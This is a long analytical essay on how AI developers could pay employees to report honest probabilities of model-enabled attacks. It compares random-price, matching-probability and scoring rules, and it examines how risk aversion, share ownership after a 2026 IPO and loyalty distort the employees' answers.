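In practice, small pricing errors distort the implied risk far more with the safety ticket than with the attack ticket. Suppose the employee misjudges what a ticket is worth by 2% of its price. On the attack ticket, that error is 40 cents, and the implied risk stays between 1.96% and 2.04%. On the safety ticket, it is $19.60, and the implied risk could be anywhere from 0.04% to 3.96%, which is from almost zero to nearly twice the employee's real estimate of 2%.

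Waiting for the money causes a larger problem. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2009) points out that bettors usually pay their stake at once and collect any winnings later, so a stake also depends on how much they discount future money. If the employee could earn 4% in a savings account, $980 in a year's time is worth about $942 today. A safety ticket bought at that price would imply a risk of 5.8%, nearly three times the employee's true belief. The price of the attack ticket would fall only from $20 to $19.23, which implies a risk of 1.9%. The company could fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but an analyst who overlooked the delay would conclude from the safety ticket's price that the staff were alarmed.

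Dislike of risk lowers the price an employee puts on both tickets, which reduces the estimate of danger inferred from the attack ticket and raises the one inferred from the safety ticket. The effect is tiny for the employee with $10,000 who cares about the logarithm of their wealth, whose prices of $19.08 and $978.95 imply risks of 1.9% and 2.1%. Whether it stays tiny depends on whether people judge small bets against everything they own.

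### How people treat small bets

Theorists usually assume that people are close to risk-neutral when the stakes are small. Miranda notes that the value of money is linear only when the amounts are small compared with a person's capital, and gives the game-show contestant in one example €50,000 of earlier winnings to make the assumption reasonable. On this view, a $1,000 prize should leave an engineer close to risk-neutral. But Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, cite systematic evidence that people avoid risk even at the small stakes normally used in laboratories. Someone who judged a $50 gamble against $10,000 of savings would hardly notice the risk, so the participants seem to treat the money in the experiment as separate from the rest of their wealth.

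If employees did the same, the distortion could be huge. Andersen and colleagues' 2009 paper uses the example of a bettor who values *y* dollars of winnings in proportion to *y*^0.43, a degree of caution typical of American students in earlier experiments. If this bettor thought an attack 2% likely, they would value the $1,000 ticket the same as a sure 11 cents, because 1,000 × 0.02^(1/0.43) is about 0.11. An analyst using *p* = *s*/*G* would then record a belief of about 0.01%. The formula comes from more evenly balanced gambles, so real employees may not behave this way. Still, for the same belief and the same ticket, the two assumptions give values of 11 cents and $19.08, which differ by a factor of about 170.

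A bettor's caution can raise the probability an analyst infers as well as lower it. Andersen and colleagues consider nine bookmakers whose odds imply probabilities from 10% to 90%, and a cautious bettor who believes an event is 75% likely. If the bettor must bet a fixed stake for or against the event with each bookmaker, they keep backing it until the odds imply about 93%, because the likelier side wins more often even when it pays too little. An analyst who assumed risk neutrality would overstate the belief by 18 percentage points. If the bettor may refuse, they stay out whenever the odds imply a probability between 52% and 94%. The analyst could then infer little more from the accepted bets than that the belief is between 50% and 90%.

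As a remedy, Andersen and colleagues propose measuring caution separately. Participants choose between lotteries with known chances, which shows how they respond to risk when belief is not in question. They also bet on real events. A statistical model then jointly estimates the attitudes to risk and the beliefs that best explain both sets of choices, so any doubt about a person's attitude to risk also widens the margin of error on their belief.

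In the first test of this method, in 2006, 25 students bet on whether Donald Rumsfeld would resign as US defence secretary, Tiger Woods would win the US Open and Brazil would win the football World Cup. The estimates suggested that many of these students liked risk, contrary to the usual finding, and correcting for this greatly changed the inferred beliefs. The sample is too small to be more than weak evidence about risk-taking in general, but the results do support the paper's conclusion that "inferences about subjective beliefs are fragile".

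*Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger experiment, run in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Each of 140 students used a slider to state the probability of each of several events. A scoring rule, a formula that pays according to the stated probability and the outcome, set their earnings. In one version, an answer of 50% paid $75 whatever happened, while 75% paid $93.75 if the event occurred and $43.75 if it did not. This drew cautious people towards 50%, where their earnings were certain. To measure that caution, the researchers then had each student make 45 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $100.

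On average, the students gave a Democratic victory a 71% chance. After correcting for the students' dislike of risk, the researchers put the average belief at 80%. A second model, which also allowed for how people over- or underweight probabilities when they gamble, gave 93%. For a winning margin of at least ten percentage points, the average answer was 28%, and the corrected figures were 18% and 5%. The corrections changed answers near 50% much less. For a margin of at least five points, the average answer was 59%, and the corrected figures were 62% and 65%.

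The corrections are plausible. A real-money prediction market in Iowa put the chance of an Obama victory at around 85% that week, which suggests the raw 71% was too low. But the two models, fitted to the same choices, give probabilities for the ten-point margin that differ by more than a factor of three. A statistical test favoured the model that allowed for weighting, though other models of weighting are possible. For a developer trying to decide whether a risk is 18% or 5%, or 2% or 0.5%, the choice of model could affect the estimate more than the employees' bets do.

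Weighting might cancel out caution. In the second model, students treated a probability *p* of winning the larger prize as if it were about *p*^0.72. At that rate, a 2% chance is treated as 6%, so someone who valued every dollar equally would pay $60 for the attack ticket instead of $20. This is an extrapolation, because the least likely event in the experiment came out at 5%, but it is consistent with the popularity of lottery tickets. An employee could therefore overpay for the ticket because they like long shots or underpay because they dislike risk, and we couldn't tell which from the stake alone.

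A bigger prize would give employees more reason to be accurate, but it would also make their stakes harder to convert into beliefs. With a $1,000 prize, the difference between believing 1% and believing 2% is worth $10, which may not be enough to make a busy engineer think carefully. Andersen and colleagues argue that precise answers require substantial payoffs, but they also found that people were more cautious with larger sums. On a scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 corresponds to caring about the logarithm of the winnings, their students averaged 0.49 at $25 and 0.81 at $100.

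## Payment rules that reward an honest answer

An employee who pays whatever they offer for an attack ticket will offer less than they think it is worth. The simplest remedy is to draw the price at random and have the employee buy the ticket at that price if their offer is at least as high. Other rules involve no purchase and pay employees according to the accuracy of their stated probabilities. All of these rules assume that an attack affects the employee only through the bet, which is often untrue of someone who owns company shares.

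### Buying at a random price

Under the random-price rule, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, the employee states the most they would pay for the $1,000 attack ticket. A computer then draws a price, with every amount from $0 to $1,000 equally likely. If the price is at or below the employee's maximum, they buy the ticket at the drawn price. Otherwise, they don't buy it.

Suppose an employee thinks the ticket is worth $20. If they state $10 and the computer draws $15, they miss a purchase that would have earned them $5 on average. If they state $30 and the computer draws $25, they overpay by $5. Changing the stated maximum never lowers the price, so they have no reason to understate it.

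To prove that honesty is best, let *G* be the prize, *p* the employee's probability and *r* the stated maximum as a fraction of *G*. Buying at price *z* earns *pG* − *z* on average, and the employee buys at every price from 0 to *rG*. Averaging over the draw gives an expected profit of

(1/*G*) ∫₀^(*rG*) (*pG* − *z*) d*z* = *G*(*pr* − *r*²/2).

The slope of this expression is *G*(*p* − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the profit peaks at *r* = *p*. Honesty is strictly best even if some prices are likelier than others, as long as the draw could land anywhere in the range.

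Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, their survey of these methods, that the proof holds only for a risk-neutral employee. The rule gets people to state their true price for the ticket, but that price may imply a probability far from the one they believe. The cautious bettor who believed 2% but valued the ticket at 11 cents would do best to state 11 cents, and the analyst would still record a belief of about 0.01%.

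### Matching the ticket with a known chance

The matching-probability rule replaces the price with a second gamble. The employee states the known chance of winning $1,000 that they would consider as good as the attack ticket. A computer then draws a percentage *q* between 0 and 100. If *q* is higher than the employee's answer, they get a lottery that pays $1,000 with chance *q*. If not, they get the attack ticket. The economist Edi Karni published a well-known version in 2009, though Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Ducharme and Donnell.

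Someone who believes 2% but answers 1% will regret it if the computer draws 1.5%, because they then get a 1.5% chance in place of a ticket they think has a 2% chance. Someone who answers 3% will regret it at a draw of 2.5%. In general, an employee who answers *r* gets the ticket with probability *r* and otherwise a lottery with a chance somewhere between *r* and 1. Their overall chance of winning is

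*rp* + (1 − *r*²)/2,

which again peaks at *r* = *p*.

Employees' attitudes to risk don't affect which answer is best for them, because the only possible results are $1,000 and nothing. A cautious employee and a reckless one may value a guaranteed $20 differently, but both prefer a larger chance of $1,000 to a smaller one.

The company can present the rule as a list of 100 choices. On each row the employee picks either the attack ticket or a known chance of $1,000, which rises from 1% on the first row to 100% on the last. The company then pays out the employee's choice on one row picked at random. A false answer gives the employee the less attractive option on some rows. In *Explaining the BDM*, the economist P. J. Healy notes that for the rule to reward honesty, people need only avoid gambles that are plainly worse than the alternative, and don't have to follow the standard theory of choice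 under risk. For rare attacks, the steps between rows would have to be much smaller than one percentage point, since whole percentages can't distinguish 0.2% from 0.8%.

Karni also described a "clock" version, in which the known chance climbs until the employee prefers it to the ticket and stops the clock. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* reports an experiment in which the clock measured beliefs more accurately than asking for a number when enough participants were naive about the rule. This was partly because more people found the best strategy.

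The company should pay the lottery and the ticket on the same date. If the lottery pays today and the ticket pays in a year, impatient employees will favour the lottery and appear to believe in a lower risk. Employees who dislike unknown odds, like the people in Ellsberg's problem, might also favour the lottery because its odds are known. Such an employee might think an attack 2% likely and still find a lottery with a 1% chance of winning just as attractive as the ticket. As with buying prices, the company could detect this by also asking about a safety ticket, because the two answers would add up to less than 100%.

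### Scoring the stated probability

Under a scoring rule, the employee states a probability *r*, and the company pays them once the outcome is known. The employee buys nothing, and the basic form of the rule uses no random draw. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1,000, they receive $1,000 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the attack happened and $1,000 × (1 − *r*²) if it did not. The students who used a slider to forecast the 2008 election earned money under this rule, with a maximum of $100.

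For an employee who believes *p*, the average payment is

*G*[1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *G*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²].

Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. An honest answer of 2% pays $999.60 if there is no attack and $39.60 if there is one.

A cautious person dislikes that large gap. Suppose the employee values *y* dollars in proportion to *y*^0.43, the same degree of caution that reduced the ticket's value to 11 cents. Their best answer is then about 6.3%. Compared with answering 2% honestly, this costs them less than $4 if there is no attack and earns them about $82 more if there is one. The same person would therefore appear to believe 0.01% when buying a ticket and 6.3% when answering under the quadratic rule, even though their belief hasn't changed. For someone with $10,000 who cares about the logarithm of their total wealth,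 the two figures are much closer, at 1.9% and 2.2%.

Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small to limit such distortions. According to Schlag and colleagues, Armantier and Treich proved that this works only if people become proportionally more cautious as the stakes grow. Armantier and Treich's experiment suggested that people do, as had the election study.

Theo Offerman and his co-authors found a way to correct people's reported probabilities for caution. They first asked people about events with known chances, such as the throws of two ten-sided dice, and recorded how far each person's answers were from the true chances. If an employee reports 6% when the chance is known to be 2%, the analyst can later read a 6% answer about an attack as a belief of 2%. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) presented an early form of this method in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*.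 The method needs no formula for how people value money or weight probabilities, because the analyst works out the correction from each person's own answers.

The method fails when someone gives the same answer to many different chances. *Lossed in Translation* recounts that in the 2009 test, 93 people gave 50% as their answer more than three times as often as they should have. An analyst can't tell what those people believed. The known chances in that test also went no lower than 5%, so a developer would have to run its own exercise with chances of 1% or 2%, and then assume that employees answer questions about an attack the way they answer questions about dice. This takes time, and Offerman and his co-authors argue that the method is most attractive when there are many events to ask about.

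### Paying in chances of a prize

Schlag and van der Weele proved in 2013 that if the company doesn't know how each person values money, no scoring rule that pays fixed sums can make honesty the best choice for everyone. Paying in chances to win a prize avoids this problem, for the same reason that the matching-probability rule does.

Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule turns the quadratic score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. The employee states *r*. After the question resolves, a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the attack happened, the employee wins $1,000 when at least one number is below *r*, a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*)². If it did not happen, they win when at least one number is above *r*, a chance of 1 − *r*². An answer of 2% gives a 3.96% chance of the prize after an attack and a 99.96% chance otherwise.

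The algebra is the same as before, so the overall chance of winning peaks at *r* = *p*. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the general principle that the chance of receiving the larger of two rewards should be proportional to a sound score. When Harrison and colleagues tried this with the quadratic rule, their participants answered as if they were risk-neutral.

The binarized rule is more demanding for employees than the list of choices. To see that honesty is best, an employee has to combine their own 2% estimate with the two chances on offer, working out 0.02 × 3.96% + 0.98 × 99.96%, and compare the result with the same calculation for every other answer. Healy (2026) explains in his course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, that honesty is guaranteed to be best only for people who combine chances in this way. With the list of choices, an employee only has to pick the better option on each row.

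### Twenty cents for the truth

These proofs show which answer is best for the employee, but the employee also has to care enough to give it. Under the random-price rule, answering *r* instead of *p* costs *G*(*p* − *r*)²/2 on average. An employee who believes the risk is 2% but reports 0 therefore loses only 20 cents on average, and the false answer removes the risk entirely from the company's estimate.

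The table shows how much two false answers cost under each rule for an employee who believes the probability is 2% and cares only about the average payment. The logarithmic rule, explained below, has no maximum loss.

| Rule | Cost of reporting 0 | Cost of reporting 0.2% | Average net payment to an honest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price, $0 to $1,000 | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.20 |
| Random price, $0 to $100 | $2.00 | $1.62 | $2.00 |
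| Matching probability, 0 to 100% | $0.20 | $0.16 | $500.20 |
| Matching probability, 0 to 10% | $2.00 | $1.62 | $52.00 |
| Quadratic or binarized, $1,000 maximum | $0.40 | $0.32 | $980.40 |
| Logarithmic, $1,000 per unit | Unlimited | $28.21 | −$98.04 |

The last column shows that some rules work badly for rare events. With draws from the full range, the matching-probability rule gives most employees a lottery with roughly even odds, so the company spends about $500 per person for a 20-cent incentive. Restricting the draws to between 0 and 10% makes the incentive ten times stronger and cuts the cost by 90%.

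According to a result in Healy's slides, any rule that pays in chances of a prize has a limited total amount of incentive to distribute over the possible beliefs from 0 to 1. The quadratic score spreads it evenly, so misreporting by a given amount reduces the chance of winning equally whether the true belief is around 50% or around 2%. If a developer expects beliefs near 2%, most of that incentive applies to beliefs it expects nobody to hold. Restricting the draws concentrates the incentive near 2%.

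Under this restriction, anyone who believes more than 10% has no reason to reveal how much more, so the company would lose detail about its most worried employees. The range might also influence the answers. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) finds that uninformative features of a question's design shift people's reported beliefs even when the incentives are sound. Employees who see a scale from 0 to 10% may move their answers towards its middle, and $2 is a weak incentive to report what they actually believe.

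A logarithmic rule penalises understated risks far more heavily. The employee states *r*, and their score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened, multiplied here by $1,000. The average score is

$1,000 × [*p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*)].

Under the logarithmic rule, an employee receives $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, they owe money whether or not there is an attack. If they believe the probability of an attack is *p* and report *r*, the slope of their expected payment is proportional to *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero at *r* = *p*, where the expected payment is highest. An employee who believes the risk is 2% and reports it honestly owes $20 if there is no attack and $3,912 if there is one. Reporting 0.2% instead would reduce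 the debt without an attack to $2 but raise the debt after an attack to $6,215. By their own 2% estimate, this would leave them $28 worse off on average, about 87 times the penalty under the quadratic rule. An employee who reported 0 would owe an infinite sum after an attack.

Few people would agree to owe their employer $6,000, and those who did might exaggerate the risk to protect themselves. For example, an employee with $10,000 who cares about the logarithm of their wealth would do best to report 3.0%. The company could instead set a lowest permitted answer of 0.1% and give everyone a fee large enough to cover the worst debt. If the rule were scaled so that nobody received more than $1,000, a false answer of 0.2% would cost about $4.08, still some 13 times the quadratic penalty. Because the score would have a minimum and a maximum, the company could also pay it as a chance of winning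 $1,000, which would remove the effect of caution. However, employees would have no incentive to distinguish between beliefs below 0.1%.

Reinhard Selten criticised the logarithmic rule as too sensitive to small errors at small probabilities. Whether that is a fault depends on what counts as a small error. The quadratic rule treats the gap between 0.2% and 2% the same as the gap between 48.2% and 50%. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the first gap could be the difference between an acceptable risk and one ten times larger.

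### When people see how the rule works

Incentives this weak might fail to motivate people, and an experiment in Pittsburgh suggests they can also mislead people. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question with an obvious right answer. Each student saw a red urn and a blue urn, learned the chance that a computer would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and then reported that chance on a slider. Any other number counted as a false report. Students did this ten times, with an $8 prize at stake.

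All the students read that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning. About 60 of them also saw how each possible answer would change their chances, and 41.5% of their reports were false. A similar group also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, and 32.5% of its reports were false. A third group had the same payment rule but saw none of the numbers, and only 21.7% of its reports were false. Half the students in the third group were truthful every time, compared with 15% of those who saw the numbers. Only one of the 60 students in the third group asked afterwards how the payment had worked.

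The students who saw the numbers tended to shift their answers towards 50%. This is tempting because someone told that the chance of red is 80% can report 70% and raise their chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the result isn't red, while lowering it only from 96% to 91% if it is. Their overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents with an $8 prize. Students' attitudes to risk did not predict who shifted their answers. In a separate test, Danz and colleagues showed people the pairs of chances without asking for a belief, and most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

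A fourth group began without the numbers but learned after each round what chance its answers had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Developers that question the same staff before every release could see a similar rise.

The experiment included no chance below 20%, so it doesn't show what would happen at 2%, but the temptation would be similar. By reporting 12% instead of 2%, an employee would raise their chance of winning the prize from about 4% to 23% if there is an attack, and lower it from 99.96% to 98.56% if there isn't. With a $1,000 prize, this would cost the employee $10 on average and make the risk look six times as large.

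Shifts towards the middle can also hide differences between groups. An earlier study had found that men were more overconfident than women about their performance in a contest. When Danz and colleagues repeated it online with the binarized rule, they found the same gap when participants did not see the payoff numbers and no gap when they did. A developer comparing its safety team with its product team could miss a real disagreement for the same reason.

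Other researchers dispute how common the problem is. A reanalysis of the original data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards 50%. But Healy and John Kagel did not find it in a new experiment, reported in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They had pairs of students agree on an answer in writing, so that any plan to game the rule would appear in the chat. Healy reports that only two of about 60 pairs under the binarized rule, and one under the list of choices, decided to give an answer that differed from what they had said they believed. On the two easiest probability questions, between 85% and 97% of students answering alone were right. The binarized rule did best on one and worst on the other.

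Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh slider made exact answers difficult, and that the numbers, which changed on every screen, distracted people. His own results also qualify the advice to hide the details. Students who saw no details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones, and an employee estimating the chance of an attack faces a hard question. The details may have helped the other students concentrate.

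### Is payment worth the trouble?

An unpaid question avoids this complexity and, on current evidence, may produce equally accurate answers. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared an unpaid question with the binarized rule and with a version of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's random-draw procedure that pays in chances of winning a prize. Both paid methods took longer and demanded more effort. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the unpaid question, and the random-draw procedure also reduced accuracy, but by less.

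People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made fewer errors under the matching-probability rule, but this skill did not help them with the binarized rule, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the research centre's summary on 190researchblog. AI developers' technical staff are probably much better with probabilities than the average online participant, so a company that pays at all has a reason to prefer the matching-probability rule.

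In these experiments, however, the researchers supplied the information that determined the right answer, and the participants had no reason to hide it. That makes errors easy to measure, but it leaves out the main reason to pay employees for honest estimates, which is that they may want to reassure a manager or see a release go ahead. An unpaid question that works well with these participants may still work badly with employees who gain from a false answer.

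Some evidence suggests that payment helps when people report their own beliefs. In *Belief Elicitation*, Trautmann and Kuilen (2015) compared an unpaid question with five paid methods in a two-player game, and the paid answers better predicted the players' own behavior. Healy's review of earlier experiments found mixed results. In one experiment, answers varied more without payment, but in another, the quadratic rule did no better than a flat fee.

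The Pittsburgh results are not an argument against payment either, because the students who answered most truthfully were competing for the same $8 as everyone else and differed only in what they saw on the screen. For this reason, Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends explaining the list of choices in the opening instructions, leaving it off the decision screen and having people type in a number. Engineers who want to check the arithmetic could do so beforehand.

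But people may also be honest for reasons unrelated to the payment rule. Healy has begun testing a rule that pays people most if they exaggerate, by answering 0% when they think the probability is below 50% and 100% when they think it is above. Among the first 30 or so student participants, only one mentioned this strategy in the chat, and their partner dismissed it. If employees are like these students, a developer gains little by choosing a theoretically perfect rule and may gain more by asking a clear question.

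A company could test whether payment affects the answers by paying only a randomly chosen half of its staff. A difference between the two groups would show that payment had an effect, but not which group's answers were closer to what people believed.

The payment would also have to be large enough to offset incentives to misreport. Suppose an employee believes the probability is 2% but would give up $50 to avoid reporting a worrying number. Under the matching-probability rule, with draws between 0 and 10%, the prize would have to be $25,000 for a false report of 0 to cost that employee $50 on average. An honest report would then earn $1,300 on average, or about $20,800 in total for 16 people, the number Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6. A large developer could easily afford that, but $50 is a very small incentive for an employee whose shares would lose thousands of dollars if the release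 were delayed.

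## Company shares, loyalty and other personal stakes in the outcome

Under the matching-probability rule, an honest answer is best for cautious and reckless employees alike, as long as $1,000 would be worth as much to them after an attack as without one. That probably isn't true of an employee whose savings are in company shares. If an attack would make the share price collapse, the attack ticket pays out just when the employee has lost a lot of money. The ticket then works as insurance, and people often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back on average.

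In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, republished in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that the matching-probability rule works for any attitude to risk only under a "no-stakes condition", meaning that the employee has no stake in the event other than the bet.

### Why the honest answer stops being the best one

Let *v*₁ be how much the employee would value an extra $1,000 if there is an attack, and *v*₀ how much they would value it if there isn't. The attack ticket pays only after an attack, so it is worth *pv*₁ to them. A lottery with a known chance *q* is equally likely to pay in either case, so it is worth *q*[*pv*₁ + (1 − *p*)*v*₀]. The employee's best answer, *r*, is the chance at which they like the two equally:

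*r* = *pv*₁ / [*pv*₁ + (1 − *p*)*v*₀].

In terms of odds, this becomes

*r*/(1 − *r*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *v*₁/*v*₀.

The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the money's value to the employee after an attack to its value without one. If the employee would value the money twice as much after an attack, they report a true 2% risk as 3.9%. If they would value it less, they understate the risk, and if nobody would survive to spend the prize, their best answer is 0.

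A smaller prize doesn't remove the distortion. When the prize is small compared with the employee's wealth, *v*₁ and *v*₀ both shrink in proportion to it, so their ratio approaches the value of an extra dollar after an attack divided by its value without an attack. Kadane and colleagues report that tiny payments restore honest reporting only if people have no other stake in the event. Scoring rules have the same weakness, as do promissory notes, which resemble the attack ticket.

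### Employees paid in shares

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) describes this as a gross value, covering 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. Exercising the options would cost staff only about $5 billion, at an average of $2.91 a share.

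The average is misleading because early employees own so much. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. A typical employee would then hold closer to $10 million. The ratio in Kadane and Winkler's formula, though, depends on the fraction of an employee's wealth that an attack would destroy.

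If an employee owns only company shares and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to their wealth. An attack that cut the share price by 40% would therefore make a dollar worth 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much to them. If they believed the chance of an attack was 2%, their best answer would be 3.3%. If the attack cut the price by 90%, a dollar would be worth ten times as much and their best answer would be 17%.

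Both price falls are assumptions, because nobody has seen how investors would react to a finding that a developer's model had helped cause a $100 million attack. They might ignore it, or they might expect lawsuits and a ban. Anthropic's shares can move a long way without an attack. They opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But ordinary swings like this don't distort the answer, because they are equally likely with or without an attack.

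The best answer also depends on how much stock employees are allowed to sell. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings. The table shows the best answer, ignoring tax, for the same employee, whose actual estimate is always 2%, if they sell as much as the rules allow and keep the proceeds in cash.

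| Shares sold | Best answer if an attack cuts the price by 40% | Best answer if it cuts the price by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 17% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 2.5% | 3.9% |

Suppose a developer ran the same paid survey before and after the second sale. In the worst case, its employees' answers would fall from 9.7% to 3.9% only because they had sold some shares, and managers might wrongly conclude that the latest safeguards had reassured everyone.

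These figures also depend heavily on how risk-averse the employee is. On the scale where 0 is risk-neutral and 1 is logarithmic, an employee who had sold nothing and faced a 90% fall would still answer 2% at 0, but would answer 6.1% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. Raising the prize would reduce the distortion only if the prize were comparable in value to the shares. For a logarithmic employee with $44 million in shares and the same 90% fall, a $44 million prize would lower the answer from 17% to 6.6%.

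Shares would have the opposite effect on answers about capability. If a model proved able to replace researchers, the company's shares might well rise. An employee who thought the model had a 50% chance of proving able to do so, and expected the shares to double if it did, would do best to answer 33%. So the same employee, answering two paid questions, might overstate the chance of an attack and understate the chance of the capability that makes one possible.

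### Do people hedge like this?

A real employee might not bother to hedge. For the employee with $44 million in shares, answering 17% instead of 2% is worth about $13 if they expect a 90% fall, and answering 3.3% is worth about 8 cents if they expect a 40% fall. Someone that rich seems unlikely to do the algebra for either sum. But the 20-cent reward for answering 2% instead of 0 is unlikely to motivate them either, and a prize large enough to make people take the question seriously could also make the gain from hedging large enough to matter.

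In *Eliciting Beliefs: Proper Scoring Rules, Incentives, Stakes and Hedging* (2010), Armantier and Treich tested whether people respond to a personal stake that is easy to see. The participants were 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. They estimated the chances of outcomes from throwing two ten-sided dice, with true chances from 3% to 90%, and earned up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) under a quadratic scoring rule. Other groups each faced one change to this setup.

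One group could earn ten times as much as the ordinary group, slightly more than a graduate's starting monthly salary. Their answers moved further towards 50%, a sign of greater caution. A group paid a flat fee was less biased than the ordinary group but made more errors, such as ranking a more likely event below a less likely one.

Two further groups received a bonus if the event happened, worth either half or twice the maximum payment for accuracy. A cautious person should then report a lower probability, which earns them more if they miss the bonus. The students did so, and by more when the bonus was larger, though the shift was smaller than the theory predicted. The shift was mostly in answers about the more likely events, with no obvious difference at the smallest chances. This only slightly reassures a developer asking about a 2% risk, because the students stood to gain from the event,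 which pushes answers down, and an answer of 3% has little room to fall. The experiment had no group that stood to lose from the event, as shareholders would from an attack, and a stake of that kind pushes answers up.

The last two groups could also bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, doubling or quadrupling their money if it happened. The theory makes a startling prediction here. If an outside bet pays *k* to 1, a cautious person keeps adding to it until an extra dollar staked is no longer worthwhile, which happens when

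*p*/(1 − *p*) × *v*₁/*v*₀ = 1/*k*.

The left side is the odds they will report, so they will answer 1/(1 + *k*) whatever they believe. An employee who could bet elsewhere on an attack at 49 to 1, and wanted to stake some but not all of the money they had for it, would answer 2% whether they believed the chance was 1% or 3%. The company would learn the outside odds and nothing about the employee's belief. In practice, the students' answers varied with the true chances much more than this reasoning predicts. But those who bet more on an event also tended to understate its probability more, as if they were using the scoring rule to insure the bet.

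The students in Ouagadougou could see the bonus on the same page as the question, whereas an employee has to connect the question to their shares unprompted. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) found that how visible the link is makes a large difference. In London, 60 students decided whether to trust another player and guessed how many of the others would be trustworthy. Half earned money for both tasks, so they could hedge a trusting choice with a pessimistic guess. The other half earned money for only one task, picked at random afterwards, so they could not hedge. The two halves behaved almost identically, and nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire.

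Blanco and colleagues then made the hedge as obvious as they could. In Copenhagen, students chose X or Y and earned money if their letter differed from their partner's, and again if they guessed the partner's letter correctly. Anyone who chose X and confidently guessed that the partner would also choose X was certain to win one of the two prizes. Of the 40 students paid for both tasks, 32.5% confidently guessed that their partner would pick the same letter they did, against 16.2% of the 74 paid for only one. The groups were small and the difference was of borderline statistical significance, but 15 of the 40 explained the hedge in their own words. Some of these 15 had not hedged themselves but expected everyone else to, and chose their letter accordingly.

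An employee who holds company shares can use the ticket as a hedge, because it pays if the shares crash. This hedge is about as easy to explain as the one in Copenhagen, and many technical staff would see it at once. Whether they would act on it probably depends on the size of the prize, since $1,000 does little for someone who has just lost $9 million.

### Betting against one's own side

Loyalty pulls in the opposite direction, and for many employees it may be stronger. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered people bets against the presidential candidates and sports teams they supported. In two of the studies, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid them $5 in real money if their team lost. Optimism did not explain the refusals, and the same people accepted hedges unrelated to their loyalties. They seem to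 have refused because accepting would have signaled disloyalty, even to themselves. Larger rewards made them more willing to accept.

Calling the bet insurance or keeping it private doesn't seem to overcome this reluctance. The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams* reports that comparing the bet to insurance left fans just as reluctant. *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017) reports seven studies in which people were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own, even when the bets were private and failure paid better than success. They were as willing to bet on a stranger's failure as on their own. An engineer might therefore readily bet that a distant contractor's safeguards will fail but refuse to bet against a friend's.

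Under the matching-probability rule, someone who would refuse a free ticket that pays out if an attack happens prefers any lottery to that ticket, so they answer 0. If 45% of a company's staff did this and the rest honestly answered 2%, the average answer would be 1.1%.

Most people are probably less reluctant than that. Donkor, Götte and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Identity*, measured this reluctance among Kenyan and British football fans, who divided a betting budget between outcomes of matches. The fans sincerely overestimated their own team's chances by 10–18%. Even after allowing for this, they bet as if money won from their team's defeat were worth 17–27% less than other money. Murray (2024), in *What Soccer Fans Can Teach Us About Making Irrational Decisions*, puts the discount as high as 47% when the team was doing badly.

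An employee who owned no shares and discounted winnings from the attack ticket by 17–27% would report a 2% belief as 1.5–1.7%, and one with a 47% discount would report it as 1.1%. These distortions are small compared with those from shares, which could raise the reported figure to 17%, but they are similar in size to the effect of a 40% fall in the share price. An employee with a 40% discount who also expected such a fall would report almost exactly 2%, because the two distortions happen to cancel. A football match is also a poor stand-in for an attack with victims, since people who would accept winnings from their team's defeat might refuse them from an attack.

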